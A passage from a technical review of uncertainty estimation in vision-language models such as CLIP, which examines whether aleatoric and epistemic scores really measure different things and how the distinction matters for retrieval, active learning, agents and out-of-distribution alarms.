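Both scores are also computed as if the frozen embeddings were correct, so, like REPVLM's, they can be low even when the encoder has misplaced an image.

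### FUSE and AEUM

Two other recent methods model both kinds of uncertainty but don't report them as separate scores. One of them, FUSE, is for models that answer questions in text, and its experiments use LLaVA-1.5, which combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, FUSE fits Gaussian processes to CLIP's embeddings, as GroVE does, and summarises the predicted variances of the image and the question in one number. A regression on 500 questions with known answers turns this number into a prior guess m₀ for the uncertainty u, with variance σ₀².

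For the epistemic part, the model answers the same question n = 50 times. FUSE represents each answer as a vector and computes V, the logarithm of a determinant that grows as the vectors spread out. It assumes that V is normally distributed with mean a + nu and variance τ². Bayes' rule then combines the two parts:

m = (m₀/σ₀² + n(V − a)/τ²) / (1/σ₀² + n²/τ²)

The final score is this mean plus a margin for the remaining uncertainty. On three question-answering benchmarks, it was higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one with probability 0.883, 0.761 and 0.796. UMPIRE, which uses only the sampled answers, reached 0.862, 0.750 and 0.773. FUSE predicts errors slightly better, but a user can't tell from its single number whether to rephrase the question or distrust the model.

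FUSE's use of the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" is also questionable. It counts the spread among the 50 answers as epistemic, but the model's weights stay fixed while it generates them, and variation that remains once the weights are fixed is usually called aleatoric. For example, a perfectly informed model asked "What animal is this?" about a photograph of a cat and a dog might answer "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, and FUSE would count that spread as epistemic. The variance that FUSE calls aleatoric, like GroVE's, partly measures unfamiliarity, which is an epistemic matter.

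AEUM, a retrieval method introduced in *Aleatoric-Epistemic Joint Uncertainty Modeling for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (Chang, Song and colleagues, 2026), uses learnable "semantic tokens" to estimate the uncertainty that an input in one modality, such as text, creates in the other. It estimates the model's uncertainty with evidential learning, in which a network predicts how much evidence supports each answer. Two answers are equally probable whether each has 50 units of evidence or none, but only the lack of evidence indicates ignorance.

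AEUM uses both estimates to correct the original similarities, which changes the results a user sees. GeoFlowVLM keeps CLIP's ranking and only flags when it may be unreliable. Chang and colleagues report that AEUM improves retrieval on five video-text datasets and on COCO and Flickr30k. This supports AEUM as a retrieval method, but a correction named after one kind of uncertainty can improve a ranking without measuring that kind.

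## Whether the two scores really measure different things

Calling one score aleatoric and another epistemic implies that each responds only to its own kind of uncertainty. Researchers call this property disentanglement, and Mucsányi and colleagues define it with four conditions. Let a and e be the aleatoric and epistemic estimates for an input, and let A be the input's true ambiguity and E the model's true epistemic uncertainty about it. Across many inputs, a must have a high rank correlation with A and a low one with E, and e must have a high one with E and a low one with A.

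Nobody can observe A and E directly, so some studies rely heavily on the correlation between a and e. A very high correlation rules out disentanglement, because the two scores then put the inputs in nearly the same order. A low correlation proves much less, since a score made of random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the other score. For example, *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.21 between its two separately learned scores in five training runs on a dataset of restaurant reviews. But the epistemic score's correlation with the model's errors was below 0.03, so it gave almost no information about where the model went wrong on that dataset.

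A moderate correlation isn't always a defect either. If ambiguous inputs also tend to be unfamiliar, two perfect scores would be correlated.

### Why error prediction is not enough

The usual VLM tests check whether a score is high where the model makes mistakes, and both ambiguity and ignorance cause mistakes. Suppose a test set contains four equal-sized groups of images, which the model labels with the following accuracy.

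| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 50% |
| Ambiguous | 50% | 30% |

Overall accuracy is 56%. Rejecting either the ambiguous half of the inputs or the unfamiliar half raises it to 72.5%. A perfect measure of ambiguity and a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would therefore get the same result, so a researcher could not tell from these accuracies whether the two labels had been swapped.

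The sum of the two measures does better than either alone. If the user rejects the three quarters of the images with the highest sum, only the clear, familiar ones remain, and accuracy is 95%. With either measure alone, accuracy stays at 72.5%, because the measure can't rank the images within the half that it rates as less uncertain. Researchers who develop an epistemic score by maximising Acc@90% may therefore produce one that also measures ambiguity, and may do so to a greater extent as their results improve.

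### The ImageNet benchmark

In 2024, Mucsányi and colleagues ran what they describe as the first benchmark of disentanglement. They reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods and tested eighteen of them on ImageNet, because the other had memory and stability problems at that scale. All the models were ordinary image classifiers built on ResNet-50, with no text encoder, so the results don't apply directly to CLIP.

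The researchers measured the true ambiguity of an image by how much people disagreed about its label. They used the entropy of the labels in ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of ImageNet's validation images in which several annotators judged each image. They used a detection task for ignorance, mixing normal images with an equal number of corrupted ones, such as blurred or noisy images, and measuring how often a corrupted image got a higher score than a normal one. The corruption was at level two of five, which lowered accuracy by 27%.

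| Quantities compared on ImageNet | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Aleatoric and epistemic parts of the entropy split, twelve methods | 0.78 to 0.99 |
| Annotator disagreement and the models' epistemic estimates | at most 0.45 |
| Softmax entropy of an ordinary network and Mahalanobis score | 0.15 |
| Annotator disagreement and the best score from each method, for almost all methods | 0.37 to 0.46 |

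The entropy split failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It did no better on CIFAR-10, where the correlation between the two parts was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods, and adding corrupted images to ImageNet hardly lowered the correlations. Each part was also useful for the task meant for the other. The aleatoric part was almost always better than the epistemic part at detecting corrupted images, and the epistemic part predicted annotator disagreement quite well. *Position* reports the same pattern and concludes that an exact split is impossible.

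Some correlation is unavoidable on ImageNet, because the dataset has fewer images of the kinds that people find ambiguous, so models have higher epistemic uncertainty about them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues correlated annotators' disagreement, instead of the estimated ambiguity, with the models' epistemic estimates from a related decomposition. The highest correlation was 0.45. This may be an underestimate, because annotator disagreement is a noisy measure with many ties, and noise weakens correlations. But 0.45 is far below 0.78, and the pair of specialised scores in the third row shows that much lower values are possible.

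### Two specialised scores

The pair uses an ordinary network's softmax entropy as the aleatoric score and the Mahalanobis method as the epistemic score. The Mahalanobis method averages each class's features at several layers of the network. At each layer, it measures how far a new image lies from the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features normally vary, and a small classifier combines these distances. Mucsányi and colleagues suspect that the two scores have a low correlation because they come from different points in the network. The entropy split, by contrast, computes both parts from the same outputs.

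The Mahalanobis score was uncorrelated with annotator disagreement and was the best detector of corrupted images, as an epistemic score should be. But its small classifier had been trained on images with the same corruptions at the same level. At level three its advantage disappeared, so the method had learned to detect particular corruptions rather than epistemic uncertainty in general. The two scores also don't meet the full definition, because the ordinary network's softmax detected corrupted images too, at least as well as the weakest method in the comparison, which had an AUROC of 0.675.

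That weakest method was Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which fits a density to a classifier's features and treats low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. REPVLM and GeoFlowVLM use the same idea, and Nautiyal and colleagues cite DDU in support of their epistemic score. The embeddings and density models differ, so DDU's poor result doesn't refute these methods, but it shows that density-based scores need testing even when the argument for them is plausible.

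The Mahalanobis method was also the only one that did badly at selective classification, where every other method's accuracy averaged above 0.91 across rejection rates. A researcher who judged epistemic scores by this test, the usual one for VLMs, would therefore have discarded the score that formed the best separated pair with the aleatoric score.

### Problems with the ground truth

People can disagree about a label because the image is ambiguous or because they don't know the answer. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, and someone who can't tell two kinds of hound apart may guess. Disagreement among such annotators measures their ignorance, because a specialist would find the photograph clear. Annotator disagreement also depends on how researchers ask for labels. CIFAR-10 has at least three sets of multi-annotator labels, and Mucsányi and colleagues think the differences in how researchers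 collected them still need discussion.

The same score can track some measures of ambiguity better than others. For example, the uncertainty from Kirchhof and colleagues' contrastive model tracked cropping much better than it tracked annotator disagreement. For image-text retrieval, the number of verified matches in ECCV Caption would be a more direct but incomplete measure of ambiguity.

Corrupted images are also an imperfect test of epistemic uncertainty, because blur and noise remove information from the image. Mucsányi and colleagues use the original annotator labels only up to corruption level two, since people might label more heavily corrupted images differently. At higher levels, a good aleatoric score should therefore rise too. This could partly explain why aleatoric estimates detect corrupted images, but they also detected corruption at level two, where the researchers assume the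 original labels are still valid.

### Newer attempts at separation

Several later studies use separate estimators for the two kinds of uncertainty, as the benchmark suggests. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) cites the benchmark's results as its reason for doing so, but its two scores are still strongly correlated in easy cases, such as days with little risk of fire. This is expected because easy cases are neither ambiguous nor unfamiliar. Most of the paper's samples have low epistemic uncertainty, and many have low uncertainty of both kinds. A correlation over a whole dataset can therefore reflect the share of easy cases as much as the quality of the scores.

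*HybridFlow* (2025), a method for predicting numerical values, measures disentanglement by how close the correlation between the two scores is to zero, which does not show whether either score is right. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) also examines what each score varies with. In its experiments on detecting and tracking objects in video, the correlation between the two scores was never stronger than 0.082. The aleatoric score was higher for boxes that matched the true object badly, and its correlation with match quality was about −0.3 to −0.7. The epistemic score fell from 0.57 to 0.24 as the detector grew from the smallest version to the largest, while the aleatoric score depended mainly on the dataset.

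The fall in the epistemic score with model size is hard to interpret. A larger model can represent more, but the same data must determine more weights, so uncertainty about those weights could just as well increase. The fall shows that the score tracks ignorance only if ignorance means what a small model cannot represent. Training the same detector on more data would have been a more direct test, because epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the uncertainty that more data would reduce.

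### What the entropy split measures

The high correlations in the benchmark may come partly from the formulas. In the title of a 2023 paper, Wimmer and co-workers asked whether conditional entropy and mutual information are appropriate measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues cite the paper as a theoretical analysis of disentanglement. The table shows why someone might doubt these measures, by applying the entropy split to the next toss of a coin for people who know different things about it. The second-to-last row assumes no knowledge of the coin's bias, and the last row adds ten tosses.

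| What the person knows | Total (bits) | "Aleatoric" part | "Epistemic" part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin has two heads or two tails, with equal probability | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Nothing, so that every bias is equally likely | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Ten tosses gave ten heads | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Ten tosses gave five heads and five tails | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The person in the second row knows less about the coin than the person in the first, yet has much lower epistemic uncertainty according to the formula. Most of the second person's ignorance counts as aleatoric, because the average of the biases they consider possible is far from both 0 and 1.

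Suppose the coin has two heads. Its tosses have no randomness, so the aleatoric part should be 0 from the start. Instead it begins at 0.72 and falls to 0.36 after ten tosses, while the epistemic part falls from 0.28 to 0.05. Both parts fall as data accumulate, even though the aleatoric part is supposed to be irreducible. Most ImageNet photographs are like the two-headed coin because they have one clear label. Both parts will therefore tend to be high when a classifier has seen few similar photographs and low when it has seen many, which is the pattern the benchmark found.

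Defenders of the formula can reply that the aleatoric part is only an estimate, and that an ignorant person can't be expected to know how random a coin is. They can also defend mutual information as a measure of how much one would learn from the next observation. The person in the first row learns everything about the coin from one toss, whereas the person in the second row learns only a little. That is the right quantity for choosing examples to label, as BALD does. This defence is convincing for active learning, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that mutual information measures how much the model doesn't know.

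### Ignorance that all the models share

A different problem arises when every plausible model makes the same mistake. Suppose they all give the sketch of a cat a 10% probability of being a cat and a 90% probability of being a dog. The models agree, so the epistemic part is 0. The entropy split therefore attributes all 0.47 bits of average entropy to ambiguity, even though the drawing is clear.

The other decomposition that Mucsányi and colleagues tested, the Bregman decomposition, has a third term for this case. It divides the expected loss into three parts:

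expected loss = true ambiguity + disagreement between the models + bias

The bias is the distance between the models' central prediction and the true label distribution. In the example, the true ambiguity and the disagreement are both 0, and the bias is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. On ImageNet, most methods' uncertainty scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with the bias. The scores therefore also contained information about mistakes the models shared.

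Whether bias counts as epistemic depends on the definition. The example qualifies if epistemic uncertainty is whatever suitable data would reduce, since captioned sketches would probably correct the mistake, but not if it is disagreement between the models that fit the existing data. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, write that no definition of the two kinds is universally accepted and that rival definitions capture different sources of uncertainty. They prefer one based on posterior risk but also compare methods against the common alternatives, using 13 partly synthetic datasets they built so that they can calculate the true uncertainty under each definition. Such datasets avoid the problems with annotators and corrupted images, though a method that succeeds on them may still fail on CLIP's embeddings.

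### One answer per input or two

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what the model may observe. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* cites a 2026 proof that no function of a model's predicted probabilities can distinguish the two. Its own scores come from separate learned parameters, which the proof doesn't cover. The proof also doesn't cover scores computed from embeddings, such as AsymVLM's concentration and REPVLM's density, because they aren't functions of the class probabilities. This doesn't show that these scores measure the kind of uncertainty they are meant to.

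*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proposes giving the model more than one answer for each input. Someone who knows that a coin is fair doesn't change their prediction after seeing heads. Someone who considers every bias equally likely raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, because the first toss tells them something about the coin. If two answers Y₁ and Y₂ are independent once the true distribution is known, then

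Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = variance of the mean prediction across the plausible models

Any covariance between the predicted answers is therefore due to ignorance. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the covariance for the unknown coin is 1/12 and the correlation is 1/3. For the fair coin, both are 0.

The paper tests this on a one-dimensional regression problem in which the data are noisiest around x = 0. With two answers per input, the correlation between the predicted answers was large only outside the training range, and the aleatoric estimate correctly peaked at 0. With one answer per input, the covariance had the same peak as the noise, so the model could no longer separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Tripling the noise in the two-answer version did not change the epistemic estimate.

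This affects the choice of proxy dataset. COCO and Flickr30k have five independently written captions per image, so a method could learn whether one caption changes its prediction of the next. GeoFlowVLM was trained on pairs from Conceptual Captions, which has only one caption per image. A method can partly make up for this by treating similar images as repeated observations, but it then has to assume how similar the images must be.

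### Where BayesVLM belongs

VLM researchers don't apply even their own definitions consistently. Ju and colleagues mark BayesVLM as aleatoric and not epistemic in a table comparing methods. Yet the same paper defines epistemic uncertainty as the total variance of an embedding over the posterior distribution of the weights. BayesVLM is epistemic by this definition, because it approximates that variance for the part of the posterior that concerns the two projection matrices.

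Their classification seems to be based on the form of the output. Their table groups BayesVLM with PCME++, ProLIP and AsymVLM as methods based on probabilistic embeddings, and all four represent an input as a distribution around a point. But the distributions have different sources. PCME++ learns its variances from ambiguous image-text pairs, so "a pet" should keep a wide distribution however much training data there is. BayesVLM's variance comes from uncertain weights and shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. In the earlier example with 96 photographs and 4 drawings, a new drawing had a variance factor of 1.25, which would fall to 0.23 with a hundred times as many images in the same proportions.

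The best entry for BayesVLM would be "epistemic" for the variance of its embeddings and "both" for its predictions. Baumann and colleagues pass the uncertain embeddings through a softmax. Each plausible pair of matrices gives its own class probabilities, which can be spread across classes because an image is ambiguous. Applying the entropy split to these probabilities estimates both kinds of uncertainty, and BALD already uses the epistemic estimate.

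Ju and colleagues exclude the methods they classified as aleatoric only, so they do not compare REPVLM with BayesVLM, one of its most natural competitors. Nautiyal and colleagues also leave out BayesVLM, but because it needs access to the encoders' last layers.

Correcting the label doesn't settle what the score measures in practice, because a variance that comes from the weights can still rank images almost exactly as an estimate of ambiguity does. The twelve methods in the ImageNet benchmark included a Laplace approximation over a network's last layer, the technique behind BayesVLM, and its aleatoric and epistemic estimates were as entangled as those of the other methods.

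### A crossed test

A stronger test would vary ambiguity and familiarity independently and compute both scores for every input. It could use the class prompts "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" with four groups of images of equal size.

| Image | Aleatoric score should be | Epistemic score should be | A mixture would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | low | low | low |
| Photograph of a cat and a dog | high | low | medium |
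| Sketch of a cat | low | high | medium |
| Sketch of a cat and a dog | high | high | high |

For each score, the researchers would calculate an ambiguity effect and a familiarity effect. The ambiguity effect is the average change in the score from one animal to two, with the style held fixed. The familiarity effect is the average change from photograph to sketch, with the animals held fixed. A good aleatoric score has a large ambiguity effect and a familiarity effect near zero, and a good epistemic score has the reverse. Because the groups are the same size, ambiguity and familiarity are uncorrelated, so the allowance made for ImageNet, a correlation of up to 0.45, would no longer apply. A clear correlation between the two scores would count against at least one of them.

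Before trusting the result, the researchers would have to check that people recognise the sketches as easily as the photographs, since a crude drawing is ambiguous as well as unfamiliar. They would also have to check that the encoder is worse at sketches, which may not be true of a model trained on billions of web images.

A neater test uses captions. Translating an English caption into Swahili leaves the set of matching images the same, but makes the caption unfamiliar to an encoder trained mainly on English. The aleatoric score should be similar for a caption and its translation, but higher for vague captions in both languages. The epistemic score should be higher for the translations, however vague or precise they are. Length could confound the comparison, because the text encoder may split unfamiliar words into more tokens.

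The most direct test changes the training data and keeps the test inputs fixed. Researchers could train two small CLIP models, one with captioned sketches and one without, and score the same drawings with both. Adding the sketches should lower the epistemic score and leave the aleatoric score unchanged. This would test the definition, because epistemic uncertainty is the kind that suitable data reduce. Mucsányi and colleagues mention a similar follow-up for image classifiers, in which de Jong and co-workers reduced the amount of training data.

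One of the expected results may be unattainable, because an encoder may be unable to judge the ambiguity of an input it doesn't understand, just as someone who knows no Swahili can't tell a vague Swahili word from a precise one. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* reports this problem in its regression experiments. Far from the training data, the two estimates could still be strongly correlated, and the paper recommends mostly discarding the aleatoric estimate there. It would therefore be fairer to judge the aleatoric score's accuracy on familiar inputs, and to check separately whether unfamiliarity alone raises the score.

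### Which VLM studies come near it

Nautiyal and colleagues have nearly the range of data needed for the crossed test. Their retrieval datasets vary in ambiguity and their classification datasets vary in familiarity, but they test each score on only one of these two kinds of dataset, mainly against the model's errors. Their results therefore don't show whether unfamiliar captions get high aleatoric scores or whether ambiguous images get high epistemic scores. GeoFlowVLM could supply the missing scores, since it also learns the density of captions and could treat rare captions as unfamiliar.

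The HierarCaps experiments with AsymVLM and ProLIP control ambiguity better because the captions become more specific while the image stays the same. But neither experiment varied familiarity, and general captions such as "water sports" may be more common in web data than detailed ones.

In Chun and colleagues' experiments with ProLIP, the variance rose more for partly covered images than for adversarially attacked ones, as an aleatoric score should. But attacked images are deliberately misleading, not just unfamiliar, and no image in the experiment was both covered and attacked.

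Baumann and colleagues varied familiarity most cleanly, by refitting BayesVLM's posterior on other images, which couldn't have changed the ambiguity of the test images. But this changed only what the posterior treated as familiar, not what the encoder had learned. Their published comparison also covers accuracy and calibration, whereas a crossed test would need separate aleatoric and epistemic scores for each image.

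Adding a Swahili translation of each of the 4,000 test captions in HierarCaps would give 8,000 captions that vary in both ambiguity and familiarity.

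## What goes wrong when a system cannot tell the two apart

A crossed test is worth running only if someone would respond differently to ambiguity and ignorance, as they would in many applications. For example, a search program that confuses the two may ask a user to reword a query that was already clear, or send a specialist a photograph too blurred for anyone to interpret.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

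When an input is ambiguous, the missing information is outside the model, and the user or a better photograph may supply it. If the input is good enough but the model lacks the knowledge to interpret it, the system needs other training data, another model or a person who knows the subject.

| Case | Cause | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query "a pet" | Ambiguity | Ask "cat or dog?" or show both | More captioned photographs of pets |
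| A badly blurred X-ray | Ambiguity | Take another X-ray | A second opinion on the same X-ray |
| A clear sketch of a cat | Ignorance | Captioned sketches, or a model trained on drawings | A more detailed drawing in the same style |
| A clear X-ray of a rare disease | Ignorance | A specialist | Another X-ray |

*JUCAL* gives similar advice for whole datasets. If epistemic uncertainty dominates, labelling more examples is more promising than measuring more about each one. The reverse is true if aleatoric uncertainty dominates, provided that there is something useful left to measure. A hospital could compare the two kinds of uncertainty before paying for more labelled X-rays or a second view of each chest.

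### What the wrong remedy costs

An invented example shows how much the distinction can matter. Suppose the penalty is 20 for an error, 1 for asking the user a question and 5 for consulting a specialist. Half of the difficult cases are ambiguous and half are unfamiliar to the model. Without help, the model gets half of each kind wrong. The right remedy cuts the error rate to 5%, while the wrong one leaves it unchanged.

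Asking a question about an ambiguous case then gives a loss of 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2, while asking the same question about an unfamiliar case gives a loss of 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11.

| Policy | Ambiguous case | Unfamiliar case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the remedy with two perfect scores | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Always ask | 2 | 11 | 6.5 |
| Always do both | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Answer without help | 10 | 10 | 10 |
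| Always use the specialist | 15 | 6 | 10.5 |

Always using the specialist costs more than doing nothing, assuming specialists can't help with ambiguous cases. If they could halve the errors in those cases by guessing what the user meant, the policy would cost 8 on average, still twice the cost with perfect scores.

Real scores are imperfect. If a system uses them to pick the right remedy for a share q of each kind of case, its average cost is 13 − 9q. This is lower than the average cost of always asking only if q is above 72%, and entangled scores may not be accurate enough for that.

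The program can also do well with only one score by asking about every difficult case, recomputing its total uncertainty after the reply, and sending the cases that are still uncertain to the specialist. This costs 1 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 4.5, so perfect separation would save only another 0.5. The method works if the reply reliably lowers the score in ambiguous cases and leaves it high in the others. It is less attractive if questions are expensive or there is no user to ask, as with a satellite image.

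The losses also depend on the mix of cases. If nine in ten are ambiguous, always asking gives a loss of 2.9, compared with 2.4 for perfect scores. If nine in ten are unfamiliar, the specialist is the best single remedy, with a loss of 6.9, compared with 5.6 for perfect scores.

### An experiment with two remedies

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar choice with language-model agents that handle customer requests. The agents work with text and don't use CLIP, but they can resolve uncertainty in two distinct ways, by asking the customer or by looking something up. When a customer wants a "later" flight, only the customer knows how much later. The ticket number is in the airline's system, so asking for it wastes the customer's time.

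Their program samples five interpretations of the customer's goal and estimates the probabilities of the agent's possible next actions under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the agent asks the customer. If the action stays uncertain within each interpretation, the agent looks for more evidence. The program checks for ambiguity first because the right fact to look up may depend on what the customer wants.

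Li and colleagues use the same arithmetic as the usual entropy split but reverse the labels. They call the mutual information aleatoric, because in their setup it measures disagreement between interpretations of a request rather than between models, and they call the remaining entropy epistemic. They describe these as working labels for where the missing information is, so the experiment is better evidence for matching remedies to causes than for any particular way of measuring those causes.

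They tested the agents on 115 simulated retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

| How the agent gets information | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added questions or checks | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Only asks the customer | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Only looks things up | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| A prompted language model chooses | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
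| The two uncertainty scores choose | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

The cost example assumes that the wrong remedy does nothing, and the retail result for looking things up is close to that. Choosing the remedy by uncertainty has the best average and needs the fewest steps, but it beats always asking by only about three retail tasks and fewer than two airline tasks. Its advantage is more credible because on a newer benchmark with an additional telecom domain, it succeeded on 29.0% of tasks, compared with 24.8% for only asking and 26.3% for only looking things up. These results all come from experiments with simulated customers.

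### Why temperature scaling can't choose a remedy

Temperature scaling multiplies every input's scores by the same number, whatever made the input difficult. Suppose a two-class model gives 90% confidence to two equally large groups of images, one ambiguous and one unfamiliar, and labels 80% of the ambiguous images and 60% of the unfamiliar ones correctly. Multiplying the scores by 0.39 lowers every 90% to 70%. The model is now calibrated over the two groups together, but it is underconfident on the ambiguous images and overconfident on the unfamiliar ones, and a user still can't tell from the confidence which group an image belongs to.

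With two classes, temperature scaling can't change how images rank by uncertainty. The confidence in the top class is 1 / (1 + exp(−tΔ)), where Δ is the difference between the two cosines, and this confidence rises with Δ at any positive t.

With more classes, changing t can change which image gets the more confident prediction, but for reasons unrelated to the cause of the uncertainty. Suppose one image has a single rival class 0.01 below the top cosine, and another has fifty rivals 0.03 below it. At t = 100, the first image's top class gets a probability of 73% and the second's gets 29%. At t = 300, they get 95% and 99%, because raising t makes the closeness of rivals matter more than their number. Either pattern could come from a vague image or from one whose embedding is badly placed.

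Temperature scaling makes little difference to error detection in practice. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP's highest softmax probability to detect its errors on 13 classification datasets. The average AUROC, here the probability that a random error looks more uncertain than a random correct prediction, was 0.818 before temperature scaling and 0.820 after. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) found changes of about 0.001 or less on five datasets with the same encoder.

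A temperature that varies with the input, such as AsymVLM's κ, can reorder images more usefully. But it is still one number, and it can be low either because the caption is vague or because captions like it were rare in the adapter's training data.

### Retrieval

Ambiguity may do little harm in ordinary image search, because someone who searches for "a pet" and gets a page of cats and dogs can pick one. It matters more when a program automatically acts on the top result or decides whether to interrupt the user.

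*Over the Top-1* (Gomez, 2025) proposes three scores for such a program that require no training. The simplest is the cosine similarity between the query and its top result. Another is how consistently the same item comes first when the search is repeated with Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble. The third is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation that changes the top result, where a small one counts as a sign of uncertainty. Gomez reports better calibration than learned probabilistic methods on two standard retrieval benchmarks.

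A simple calculation shows what a perturbation score responds to. Let a query have cosines s₁ and s₂ with its two best images, x₁ and x₂. If the perturbation moves the query's embedding and we ignore the curvature of the sphere, the shortest move that produces a tie has length

(s₁ − s₂) / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

For cosines of 0.30 and 0.28, the score is 0.014 if the two image embeddings are at right angles and 0.10 if their cosine with each other is 0.98. The same gap in cosine therefore gives higher confidence when the top two images are near-duplicates, which is sensible because swapping them would matter less.

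A near tie between different images gives a short distance to the boundary between them, whatever the cause. "A pet" lies near the boundary between cats and dogs because it fits both, while a sketch may lie there because the encoder placed it badly. If the encoder mistakenly places the sketch deep among the foxes, the distance is long and the program looks confident.

The consistency score can mistake a near-tie between results for ignorance, because dropout and ensembles vary the model and small variations can change which result comes first. Suppose that for the query "a pet", half of the sampled models give the cat photograph 50.1% and the dog 49.9%, while the other half give the reverse. The models almost completely agree, and the mutual information is close to zero, yet the top result changes half the time. A program that treated this inconsistency as ignorance would send the query to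 a specialist. This argument is based on the score's design, and Gomez's calibration results don't test it.

A related mistake can affect programs that adapt a model while people are using it. Many do so by minimising entropy, which sharpens the similarities between a query and the candidates. Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unified Confidence Adjustment for Robust Cross-Modal Retrieval under Test-Time Distribution Shifts* that too much sharpening can distort the similarities between close candidates and lead to miscalibrated updates. In principle, ambiguity makes this worse, because a near tie is the right output for a query such as "a pet" and minimising entropy pushes the model to favour one candidate.

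Medical retrieval, where a program finds reports that match an X-ray, faces both kinds of uncertainty at once. Gowda et al. (2025) point out that most methods assume consistent data quality, which is rare in medical imaging. A hospital has good reason to want separate scores, because it would repeat a poor scan but refer an unusual finding to a specialist. The available experiments mostly don't test this separation. *MedProbCLIP* (2026) represents chest X-rays and their written reports as distributions, and finds better retrieval, calibration and selective prediction than with CLIP-style models that use point embeddings. This helps a hospital decide which matches to trust, but not whether to order a new scan or call a specialist.

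### Choosing data to label

Active learning gives the clearest reason to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A program that uses total uncertainty to choose which images to label will keep choosing ambiguous ones, whose labels may improve the model very little.

Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, tested this in an artificial world where they could calculate the true ambiguity. They trained a normalizing flow, a reversible network with exact densities, for each class of images, such as cats, dogs and wild animals. They then generated new images from the flows and used Bayes' rule to compute the exact probability p(y | x) of each class. For a classifier with predictions q(y | x), the average loss splits into

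average entropy of p + average KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy measures the ambiguity that no classifier can remove, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the classifier's predictions are from the truth. Khorasani and colleagues report that selecting images by this divergence made better use of labels than standard scores, which do not distinguish informative images from ambiguous ones.

The experiment shows how much perfect separation would help. No real program can select images this way, because it would need to know p(y | x) already, and then it wouldn't need labels. Baumann and colleagues' results with BayesVLM are more realistic, and they sometimes show an advantage over well-targeted entropy selection only in confidence.

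The same artificial world shows that collecting more labels isn't always the best way to reduce epistemic uncertainty. With the animal images, the irreducible loss was 0.012 nats. As the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, a ResNet's remaining error fell from 0.160 to 0.026 nats, while that of a Vision Transformer trained from scratch fell only from 0.131 to 0.117. The transformer's error was still almost entirely epistemic, but a different architecture or pretraining would have reduced it more than further images of the same kind.

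Active learning results also depend on how epistemic uncertainty is measured. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared several measures, and the best was based on whether plausible models differ on the most likely class. Models can assign different probabilities to an image's classes and still predict the same class, and labelling such an image does little for accuracy.

In medicine, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-as-Evidence*, built two separate scores on a frozen BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for medical images. A small network predicts the total strength of evidence λ for an image. With K classes, "vacuity", or lack of evidence, is

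K / (λ + K)

"Dissonance" is high when the evidence is divided between classes, as when an X-ray is consistent with both pneumonia and fluid in the lungs. Over five rounds of labelling, the program gradually shifts from selecting images with high vacuity to selecting images with high dissonance, to cover unfamiliar diseases early and refine difficult boundaries between classes later.

With 20% of the images labelled, the method averaged 82.6% accuracy across ten public datasets, compared with 77.4% for selection by entropy and 68.0% for random selection. The gain is substantial but may not come from separating the scores. A version that computed vacuity and dissonance from an ordinary classifier had an accuracy of 73.4%, lower than with entropy. Accuracy rose to 78.6% with BiomedCLIP's similarities and to 82.6% with the network that predicts λ. The main comparison has no version that computes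 a single score from the same evidence.

The training loss also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. One of its terms pulls λ towards the inverse of BiomedCLIP's softmax entropy. Suppose there are four classes and the softmax splits an image's probability evenly between two of them, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. If λ reached its target of 1.44, vacuity would be 0.74. For a clear image with an entropy of 0.1 nats, λ would be 10 and vacuity 0.29. The ambiguous image would therefore count as lacking evidence, even if the model had seen thousands like it.

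### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

A detector for out-of-distribution inputs should respond only to epistemic uncertainty. If it uses total uncertainty, it will flag familiar but ambiguous images, and people may learn to ignore its warnings. It can also fail to flag inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) gives experimental evidence of the silent failure. It compared the entropy of CLIP's predictions on normal images from 16 datasets with the entropy on adversarially altered versions. On most of the datasets, the predictions had lower entropy for the altered images, even though the alterations cause errors. An alarm that triggers above an entropy threshold would therefore be less likely to flag an altered image than the original. Naturally unfamiliar images may behave differently.

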